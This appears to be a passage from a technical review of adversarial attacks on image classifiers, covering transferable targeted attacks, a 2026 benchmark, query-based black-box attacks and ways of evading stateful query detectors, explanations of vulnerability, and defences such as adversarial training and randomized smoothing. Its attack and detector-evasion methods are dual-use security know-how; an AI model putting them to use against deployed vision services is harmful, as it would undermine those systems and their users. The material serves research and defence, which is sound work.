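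An earlier attack, from *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), runs the surrogate on both the whole image and a random crop, and rewards similarity between their features. Adding this similarity score improved several existing attacks, by an average of 6 points in one case. The gain with the logit loss was small, probably because the target's logit can grow without limit and soon outweighs the similarity score, which is bounded.

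### Several surrogates and mixed features

An attacker with several surrogates can average their losses, so that changes that help on only one surrogate count for less. Zhao and colleagues replaced a single ResNet-50 with four ResNets of different depths. In a test with ten target classes, the success rate rose from 75.9% to 99.4% on DenseNet-121 and from 72.5% to 97.7% on VGG-16. The gains were larger when the perturbation limit was halved to 8/255, from 44.5% to 92.6% on DenseNet-121 and from 46.8% to 87.0% on VGG-16.

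Feature mixing gets some of this variety out of a single surrogate. A network turns the image into lists of features, layer by layer, and clean feature mixup (CFM) blends those features with features from unrelated, unaltered images:

mixed feature = (1 − a) · attacked feature + a · clean feature

If the attacked feature is 0.8, the clean one is 0.2 and a is 0.5, the next layer receives 0.5. The perturbation has to produce the target class despite this interference, which changes at every step.

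The clean features come from random images and are not chosen to hinder the attack. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a small disturbance that is trained to hinder it. The attacker uses the same backward pass to adjust the image to lower the loss for the target class and the disturbance to raise it. Each step updates only about a tenth of the eligible layers, chosen at random. When Liang and colleagues mixed clean features into all eligible layers at every step, the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 3.8% and the attack almost never succeeded.

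The table compares targeted success rates for a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 300 attack steps. The convolutional averages cover nine victim models and exclude the surrogate, which the published averages include.

| Method | ResNet-50 to convolutional | ResNet-50 to transformers | Inception v3 to convolutional | Inception v3 to transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 44.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
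| Clean feature mixup | 72.0% | 21.8% | 32.9% | 8.9% |
| Feature tuning mixup | 75.1% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 11.5% |
| Feature tuning mixup, two disturbed copies | 77.4% | 29.8% | 46.2% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from mixing in clean features, and the trained disturbance adds 3 to 5 points. Using both networks as surrogates raised the transformer average for feature tuning mixup to 42.9%, but the time per image rose from 1.5 to 4.5 seconds.

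### The 2026 benchmark

Published success rates are hard to compare because studies use different victim models and settings. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested many of them under common conditions: 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255, 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted, and usually ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

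The victim models were three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended models. The table groups the published targeted success rates by these types and lists the surrogate separately. HGD, a defence that cleans the image with a trained denoiser, has its own column because its results differ so much from the rest.

| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Convolutional | Transformer | HGD | Other four defences |
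|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T: changing mix of transformations | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| M3D: trained generator | 88.5% | 76.0% | 51.3% | 80.2% | 1.5% |
| Everywhere: many regions aimed at the target | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 56.3% | 0.6% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 54.7% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 0.4% |
| TTP: trained generator | 71.1% | 52.3% | 24.7% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| SIM: generator given a target image | 69.4% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.3% | 0.4% |
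| ODI: image pasted onto 3D objects | 98.8% | 24.7% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 0.1% |
| Logit margin | 56.5% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 32.6% | 0.1% |
| IDAA: local mixing of attacked images | 34.3% | 16.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FFT: fine-tuning in feature space | 97.3% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Po+Trip: distance-based loss | 100.0% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
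| Self-universality (2022) | 100.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Targeted transfer between undefended networks is no longer rare. L2T's rates are close to those the benchmark reports for GRA, a strong untargeted attack, though L2T had thirty times as many steps. GRA caused errors on 83.3% of images on the convolutional victims and 63.0% on the transformers. Among the transformers, ViT was the hardest to attack, at 41.5%, and Visformer the easiest, at 93.6%.

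Wang and colleagues report that some published methods don't beat established baselines under equal conditions, and suspect that earlier comparisons weren't always fair. In the table, logit margin, from 2023, does no better than the plain logit loss it was meant to improve, and FFT does worse on every group of victim models.

Some of the study's conclusions don't match its results. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, beats Everywhere on all four undefended transformers and all three convolutional networks, yet Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the state of the art among methods that transform the input. They also conclude that attacks on a network's inner features consistently outperform attacks on its logits. Clean feature mixup does outperform the logit loss, but FFT and Po+Trip, which they also class as feature attacks, do worse than it.

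The low rates for the logit loss also need careful interpretation. It made VGG-16 predict the target class on 22.8% of images here, compared with 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' study. The benchmark tests methods separately instead of combining them, so the logit loss may have run without the random resizing it depends on. It also succeeded on only 57.2% of images on the surrogate itself, which suggests a problem with the set-up, since 300 steps with full access to the gradients should nearly always be enough.

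Using several surrogates doesn't guarantee transfer. Plain averaging over several networks made the transformers predict the chosen class on only 0.6% of images. MBA, which attacks many slightly different versions of a fine-tuned surrogate, succeeded on 40.7%. SASD-WS, which retrains the surrogate so that its loss changes more gradually, succeeded on 38.0%.

Nearly every method failed against four of the five defences. The table omits one row, for a method called OPS, which shows 36% to 49% on these four, but those figures are probably ordinary error rates entered by mistake. Even weak untargeted attacks in the benchmark leave the adversarially trained model with an error rate of about 40%.

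These failures don't show that the defended models are secure, because the surrogates were undefended. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that attacks can transfer poorly between two networks of the same architecture if only one is defended, but that defences of the same kind share many weaknesses. An untargeted attack computed through one image-cleaning defence succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images against other such defences, with perturbations of only 4/255. The surrogate and the victim used the same classifier behind the defence, which made the attack easier.

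### Attacks on commercial services

Liu and colleagues also carried out successful targeted attacks on Clarifai, an online service whose model and training data they didn't know. Zhao and colleagues measured how often such attacks work on Google Cloud Vision, using 100 images computed on four surrogate models. The logit loss produced the target label on 18 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy. Each loss removed the correct label on 51 images.

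The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. An attack counted as a success if the target, or a label with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in that list. The 18% figure is therefore generous, and it comes from a version of the service that is several years old.

### Estimating gradients from scores

An attacker who can see the victim's scores doesn't have to rely on a surrogate. They can add a small random pattern to the image, subtract the same pattern from it, and compare the target's score s in the two cases. Averaging over many random patterns u gives an estimate of the gradient:

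estimated gradient = average of [ s(x + σu) − s(x − σu) ] / (2σ) · u

Here σ is a small number that sets the strength of the patterns. If adding a pattern gives "owl" a score of 0.012 and subtracting it gives 0.010, the pattern helps and gets a positive weight. The attacker then takes an ordinary gradient step and starts again.

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so testing each one separately, with two queries per value, would take 301,056 queries per step. Testing fifty random patterns takes only 100 queries but gives a poor estimate of the gradient. Its alignment with the true gradient is about √(50/150,528), or 0.018, where 1 would be perfect. Using coarse patterns on a 32-by-32 grid in three colours reduces the number of values to 3,072, which raises the alignment to about 0.13 for the part of the gradient that such patterns can represent. Attackers can also use random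 search, as in the Square Attack, which changes square regions at random and keeps the changes that help.

A targeted attack usually needs more queries than an untargeted one because it needs more steps. At 100 queries per step, the benchmark's 10 untargeted steps would take 1,000 queries and its 300 targeted steps would take 30,000. These figures are only a rough illustration, since the real numbers depend heavily on the method, the budget and the target. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues give 10,000 queries as a usual limit for tests of black-box attacks.

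Good surrogates can nearly remove the difference. The surrogate search described earlier, which uses the victim model's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate, needed only about two queries on average, even when the target was the least likely class.

### Following the boundary when only the label is visible

Without scores, small changes to a cat picture tell the attacker nothing, because the label stays "cat". An attacker who wants "owl" can start at the other end, with a real photograph of an owl:

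1. Blend the owl photograph with the cat picture and find the point where the label changes, by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten queries narrow it down to about a thousandth of the distance.
2. Add small random patterns to the image at that point and note which ones keep the label "owl". On average, those patterns point into the owl region and the others point out of it.
3. Take a step into the owl region, then move toward the cat picture until the image is at the boundary again.
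4. Repeat until the image is close enough to the cat picture to fit the budget.

The attack starts with an image that the victim model already assigns to the chosen class, then gradually reduces its difference from the original image. If the attacker runs out of queries too early, the model labels the image "owl", but an owl is still visible in it.

An untargeted attacker can start from any image the model mislabels and follow whichever mislabeled region comes closest to the cat picture. A targeted attacker has to stay within the region the model labels "owl", which may come close to the cat picture in only a few places. A label also gives the attacker less information than a score, so label-only attacks generally need more queries.

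### Detecting a sequence of queries

Both kinds of query attack send the victim model many versions of nearly the same picture, which ordinary users rarely do. Stateful detectors store past queries so they can spot this pattern. AdvQDet, for example, converts each image into an embedding with a version of CLIP's image encoder and flags a query that is too similar to an earlier one. It then returns the earlier image's label, so the attacker learns nothing new. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious ones. GWAD examines how similar the changes between successive queries are.

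The developers of all three reported that the strongest known attack on such detectors never succeeded. Ali and colleagues tested these claims and found them overstated. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded against GWAD on 99.8% of small photographs at a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. Changing only the norm, from Euclidean to L∞, allowed the Square Attack to succeed against QPA on 32.5% of images.

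AdvQDet resisted attacks better, and only an attack designed to make successive queries look different defeated it. Ali and colleagues then combined it with random cropping and resizing of every input. The table shows the attack's success on 200 ImageNet images. A restart repeats the attack with new random choices, and successes add up across restarts.

| Budget and restarts | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
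|---|---|---|
| 0.05, none | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.05, 9 restarts | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07, 15 restarts | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.09, 21 restarts | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The attack needs a budget of 0.09, or about 23 levels, to reach its highest success rates, but its success rate was still well above zero at AdvQDet's original budget of 0.05. Restarts are a realistic threat because a detector can't store every query forever. Cropping roughly halved the success rate at the smallest budget. With 5,000 queries instead of 700 and some other adjustments, the success rate recovered only from 11% to 17% in a single run.

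In these tests, any wrong label counted as a success, and the attacker could see the victim model's scores. A targeted attack would probably do worse, because it needs more queries and each query gives the defender another chance to detect it.

Detectors can also flag harmless pictures. AdvQDet raised a false alarm for 91% of photographs of 30 km/h speed-limit signs at the looser of two similarity thresholds, and for 32% at the stricter one. Detectors have little evidence of an attack when the attacker sends a single image computed on a surrogate. Ali and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested detectors systematically against transfer attacks.

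## Why can a small pattern outweigh the object in the picture?

The linear example of the cat and the owl shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up. It doesn't explain what the changes consist of, why some work on several networks, or how one pattern can change the prediction for thousands of different pictures.

### Fragile evidence for the target class

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers learn any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people don't notice. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. A cat's ears are probably a robust feature. A faint texture that is slightly more common in cat photographs may be useful but non-robust, because an attacker can erase or reverse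 it with a small change.

If perturbations contain such features, a new classifier should be able to learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a target class for each training image and used PGD to push the image toward it. The perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2 levels per pixel value.
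3. They relabelled each image with its target class. A cat perturbed toward "deer" got the label "deer" but still looked like a cat.
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The targets were random in one version, while in the other each class's target was the next class on the list, so the target for every cat was "deer". The researchers also used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

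| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, because there each kind of object was always paired with the same wrong label in training. A classifier that had learned from the shapes would label an ordinary cat "deer". The new CIFAR-10 classifier gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of photographs and the correct label for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new classifier gave the correct label for 5.8% and the shifted one for 65.5%. It had learned almost nothing about the target classes from these perturbations, because an adversarially trained network largely ignores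 fragile features.

Researchers also tried to remove the fragile features. They rebuilt each training image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a classifier on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. Against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.25, this classifier was 48.2% accurate, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original images. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

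### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a loophole in the version with random targets. Random labels make a cat's shape useless for predicting the label, so even a very slight push toward the shape of a deer becomes informative. A linear classifier that Goh trained on ten robust features alone reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so some of the 63.3% accuracy comes from features that aren't fragile. With shifted labels, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so the loophole doesn't affect the shifted-label result, which is the more convincing of the two.

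In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the ordinary test set. Wallace regards the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. This makes their result less surprising, but something in the perturbed images must still carry the information.

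Nakkiran (2019) raises a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which constructs targeted perturbations that contain no useful features. The attack lowers the loss for the target class on one network while lowering the loss for the true class on ten others, which favours changes that exploit quirks of the first network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, these perturbations produced the target class for 98.6% of images on the first network and 0.8% on a newly trained one. Ordinary PGD achieved 99.6% and 52.1%, respectively.

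Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. The new classifier was correct on only 2.5% of ordinary photographs and gave the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible objects. With ordinary PGD, the classifier was correct on 23.7% and gave the shifted label for 40.4%. This was a weaker result than in the original study, although Nakkiran's budget was larger and limited a different norm.

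Nakkiran also made a task with no fragile features, telling almost black images from almost white ones. A simple classifier can solve it even if every pixel changes by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a tenth of the training labels were wrong, and once a network had memorised them, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost all test images. The same network was robust after one pass through the data.

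Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images. This fits their view that transfer depends on shared features. In their own tests, attacks, including targeted ones, transferred most often to the types of network that learned best from the relabelled images. The feature explanation remains well supported for ordinary PGD, but it doesn't account for every perturbation that works.

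### When the picture acts like noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, ran the classifier on the image alone, on the pattern alone and on their sum, then measured the correlations between the three lists of logits. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

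They first tried this on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the classifier gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, the label came from the photograph with the higher correlation. Correlations averaged 0.74 for the more influential photograph and 0.27 for the other. The measure is therefore a fairly good guide to which input determines the label.

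Random noise changes a photograph's logits only slightly. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the logits of the noisy image still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original. A universal pattern aimed at "sea lion" had a much larger effect on VGG-19. When the pattern was added to a photograph, the logits of the sum had a correlation close to 0 with those of the photograph and a higher correlation with those of the pattern. The pattern therefore had more influence on the network's output than the photograph, which acted like noise.

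If that is right, an attacker shouldn't need photographs of the classes the network was trained on. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted universal patterns on pictures from three unrelated collections and tested the patterns on ImageNet. COCO and VOC contain everyday objects, and Places365 contains scenes. The table shows targeted success rates at a budget of 10 levels, averaged over eight target classes.

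| Images used to compute the pattern | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Patterns computed on the unrelated pictures worked nearly as well as those computed on the original training images. Patterns computed on plain white images or random noise worked worse, but they should have worked as well if photographs acted only as noise added to the pattern. A pattern probably has to be computed on images with real edges and textures to override those features in a photograph.

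A perturbation fitted to a single image can change the label without dominating the image. When the network was given such a perturbation alone, it responded as it would to noise. When the perturbation was added to the photograph, the label changed even though the logits stayed closer to the photograph's than to the perturbation's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with the image it was fitted to.

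A pattern that dominates one network does not necessarily dominate another. The "sea lion" pattern for VGG-16 made that network predict the target class on 82.9% of images, but it worked on 13.7% for the closely related VGG-19. Outside this pair, no pattern produced the target class on more than 1.7% of images when applied to another network.

### Easier to recognise, less useful for training

Universal patterns also look different from perturbations fitted to one image. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) magnified patterns computed for ten broad ImageNet classes and could make out birds, cat heads and the outlines of cars. They cut random squares out of the patterns and tested each on its own, and the most effective squares were those that most resembled the target. Universal patterns kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted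 them sideways, while perturbations fitted to one image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) also saw regular geometric patterns when one perturbation had to change the classifier's predictions for a whole class of images.

One might expect recognisable patterns to teach a new classifier more. Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets and found the opposite. The new classifier reached 74.5% on ordinary photographs after training on image-specific perturbations, but only 23.2% after training on universal ones. They then varied the number of images that each pattern had to work on:

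| Images per pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new classifier | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The patterns' usefulness had more than halved by 16 images, but they became clearly recognisable only at around 64. A pattern that has to work across many images probably relies on a few strong cues and leaves out the many weak ones that an attack on a single image can use. Part of the gap may also arise because a classifier that sees the same pattern repeatedly can memorise it without learning anything about the class. The universal patterns also transferred less well to other networks for all ten classes, so a pattern that looks like the target to a person won't necessarily transfer well.

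### Too many features for the space

The explanations so far say little about how a network stores its features. ResNet-18 reduces each photograph to 512 numbers and computes the logits for 1,000 ImageNet classes from them. Each class has its own direction in this 512-dimensional space, and the logit measures how far the photograph's numbers reach in that direction. No more than 512 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so some of the classes have to overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the unwanted effect of one feature on another is called interference:

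reading of feature j = strength of j + Σ (strength of i) × (overlap between i and j)

Suppose "owl" overlaps with 200 unrelated features, by 0.05 with some and −0.05 with others. An ordinary picture contains only a few of these features, so their total effect on the reading for "owl" is small. An attacker can strengthen every feature with a positive overlap by 0.1 and weaken every feature with a negative overlap by the same amount. The reading for "owl" then rises by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, even though none of the changed features belongs to an owl.

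*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this link on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct class after each attack to check that it hadn't changed. The network had to represent all the evidence in a few dimensions. The table shows its robust accuracy.

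| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

A replication in 2026 found the same trend with different numbers. For three classes per dimension and two dimensions, robust accuracy was 50.4% instead of the original 31.0%, probably because the networks trained for longer. For two classes per dimension and five dimensions, it was 70.5% instead of 87.2%, because random starting points made the attack stronger. The original paper describes these starting points, but the published code left them out.

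Stevinson and colleagues also compared PGD's perturbations with the direction that their theory predicts. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and a random direction scores 0. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network is linear and the predicted direction is therefore the gradient of the gap between two logits, which PGD follows anyway. The replication found the same match in networks without superposition, even though the attacks on them failed.

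Attacks transferred more often between separately trained networks when the networks arranged their features similarly. When the inputs varied independently, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred together in pairs, 33% did. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circle, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98% transferred. The replication confirmed this trend but not all of the reasoning behind it. Stevinson and colleagues expected features that often occur together to move apart, to avoid interference, but in networks that were short of space they collapsed into almost the same direction.

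It is much less clear how far this applies to photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between classes in the last layer to predict how an attack from, say, "truck" to "car" would affect the other eight classes. With only two dimensions before the last layer, the predictions correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, but the network classified just 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. When the number of dimensions was not limited, the correlation was 0.14 under the mildest weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small) and 0.79 under the strongest, which made the network use fewer dimensions.

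An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has hundreds of dimensions in its last layer for only ten classes, so interference between classes there explains little about why it is easy to attack. The ordinary classifier of Ilyas and colleagues had 0% robust accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5. Features in earlier layers may interfere much more, but they are harder to identify. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

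### Do people respond to the same changes?

If perturbations contain real evidence for a class, people might be able to detect some of it. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, computed untargeted perturbations for each photograph on 270 networks, with ten noisy copies per network, and averaged all 2,700. They then inverted and magnified the result. Twelve people had to name the class of the original photograph from 20 options, and they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. (The average leaves out the best and worst score for each group of images.)

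People recognised the original object in the perturbation because the pattern was partly a faint negative of that object, which subtracts evidence for the true class. A targeted attack also has to add evidence for the chosen class. When Menn and colleagues altered a picture of a Siamese cat to be classified as "tiger", the averaged perturbation gave the cat orange fur and stronger stripes. They found it hard to get comparable results when the classes were very different, such as turning a cat into a "car", perhaps because each network adds different parts of a car and averaging cancels them out.

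These images were magnified, so they don't show that a perturbation at its normal strength affects anyone. In another kind of test, people guess which label a computer will give to adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* reports that people did well above chance for most of the images. That shows some insight into how classifiers go wrong, but the people may still have seen the pictures normally.

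In a more direct test of perception, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two perturbed versions of one picture, each aimed at a different class, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the version aimed at "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels. A forced choice can detect a bias far too weak to change what anyone would call the picture. Still, the result suggests that these perturbations can influence human perception as well as the output of the network used to produce them.

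### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible because they explain different things. The linear argument explains how small changes add up, while fragile features explain what many of the changes consist of and why they carry over to other networks. Dominance applies only to universal patterns. Memorised labels and interference can each make a network vulnerable even if the data contain no fragile features.

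Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the data: a texture is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues disagree and treat fragility as a property of the network, so the same texture could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with other features.

An experiment could test whether fragility comes from the data or from interference between features. It would train networks on the same photographs but vary how much room they have for features in every layer, not just the last. If fragility comes from the data, networks with more room should be about as vulnerable as those with less, and a new classifier should still learn from their perturbations in the relabelling experiment. If it comes from interference, robust accuracy should rise steadily as the features overlap less. It did in the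 artificial task, but the CIFAR-10 results so far fit the data-based view better, since the correlations were weak and the networks remained easy to fool.

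## How well do defences stop perturbations spread over the whole image?

Classifiers may be vulnerable partly because they learn fragile features. Adversarial training makes those features useless during training by perturbing the training images and keeping their correct labels.

### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss small after the worst change the budget allows:

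minimise over the weights: average over images of [ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ], with |δ(i)| ≤ ε

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with untargeted PGD:

1. The trainer takes a batch of images and runs a few PGD steps on each to raise the loss for its true class.
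2. The network processes the perturbed images, still paired with their correct labels.
3. Backpropagation supplies the gradient for the weights, and the trainer adjusts them to lower the loss.
4. The trainer computes new perturbations for the next batch, because the weights have changed.

PGD may miss the worst change, so a low training loss is no proof against a stronger attack.

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with three PGD steps therefore takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten takes about eleven times. The four main ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used three steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Single-step training only doubles the computation, but a network can learn to resist that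 one step and still fail against several smaller ones. *SORA* (2026) presents a single-step method that outperformed other low-computation methods on a 100-class version of ImageNet. A small network trained this way was 57.26% accurate on unaltered images and 18.56% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### The best results and their price

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The table gives the best model for each dataset and budget. The last column is the share of correct predictions that the attack turned into errors.

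| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

Defences have improved since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 44% of CIFAR-10 images under the same attack and budget. But an attacker can still cause errors on about a quarter of the images with changes of 8 levels.

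Defended classifiers also make more mistakes when nobody attacks them. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the defended classifiers lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Compared with the best ordinary classifier, the losses were 12.0, 17.9 and 29.5 points. The smaller figures are better estimates of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary classifiers often also differ in design and training data.

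Even the smaller figures are rough. For about half of the models, no accuracy was available for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one. One defended CIFAR-10 network was 0.17 points more accurate than the ordinary network it was compared with, but the two had different architectures. The ImageNet comparison used only exact matches.

Some of the loss in accuracy is probably unavoidable, since fragile features help classify ordinary photographs. MixedNUTS, the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest loss at 8/255, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, but it was still 4.27 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier.

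The protection also depends on the type of change. The composite attacks showed that training on noise does little against rotation and colour changes. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test defences, cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

### Training against one shared pattern

A defender who worries only about universal perturbations can change the order of the average and the maximum:

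minimise over the weights: maximum over one shared δ of [ average over images of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The attacker in this version has to use the same pattern, called a universal pattern, for every image. Suppose pattern A gives two images losses of 3 and 1, while pattern B gives them 1 and 3. An attacker who can choose a different pattern for each image reaches an average loss of 3, but one limited to a single pattern reaches only 2. A universal pattern is therefore a weaker threat, and a network that resists all noise of 8/255 also resists every universal pattern of that size.

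Training against a shared pattern takes much less computation. The trainer keeps one pattern from batch to batch, and the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the pattern, so little extra computation is needed. However, noise fitted to a single image may still work. A fair test also requires computing a new universal pattern for the finished network, because the network has learned to ignore the training pattern.

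### Any error and a chosen class

If no perturbation within a budget can make a classifier err, no targeted attack within that budget can succeed. But a classifier can resist attacks aimed at one class and still make other errors. In the linear example with the cat, the fox and the owl, a budget of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reach "fox" but not "owl".

Robust accuracy therefore limits targeted success. If the best ImageNet classifier keeps the correct label on 62.12% of images at 4/255, an attacker can get a wrong label on at most 37.88% of images at that budget. The success rate for one chosen class out of 1,000 should be far lower, but RobustBench doesn't measure it. The limit holds only if AutoAttack found every weakness, and it doesn't apply to larger budgets, such as the 16/255 common in transfer attacks.

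Defenders who are most worried about one mistake, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, could limit adversarial training to perturbations that push the network towards that label. The network might then keep more of its accuracy on unaltered images, but attackers may still find it easy to produce other wrong labels.

### A guarantee from random noise

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing gives a proof that no attack within a certain distance of the image will succeed. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies and reports the most common label. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method.

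Suppose the network labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability pA, and no other class has a probability above pB. An attacker then adds a perturbation of Euclidean length r. The largest r that cannot change the reported label follows from a worst-case argument:

1. Let u be the part of the noise that points in the attacker's direction, divided by σ. Without the attack, u follows the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0. The perturbation raises the mean to r/σ and changes nothing else.
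2. Noisy copies with a low u become rarer, and those with a high u become more common. The worst case for "cat" is that the network gives this label only to the copies with the lowest u. These are the copies with u below q(pA), where q is the inverse normal distribution function. For example, q(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of standard normal values are below 1.28.
3. After the attack, the share of copies with u below q(pA) is Φ(q(pA) − r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function.
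4. The worst case for the rival class is that it owns the copies with the highest u. Its share grows to Φ(q(pB) + r/σ).
5. "Cat" stays ahead as long as q(pA) − r/σ is larger than q(pB) + r/σ.

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r < (σ/2) · (q(pA) − q(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The guarantee doesn't depend on any assumptions about the network, so a more sophisticated attack can't break it.

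The same argument gives a larger radius for a single target class. If the network labels only 0.1% of noisy copies "owl", q(0.001) is −3.09 and the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 3.09), or about 1.09. Within that distance, "owl" cannot become more common than "cat". Another class might, because the share of "cat" could be as low as 18% at a distance of 1.09. For perturbations of size between 0.64 and 1.09, the defender can therefore rule out "owl" but not every error.

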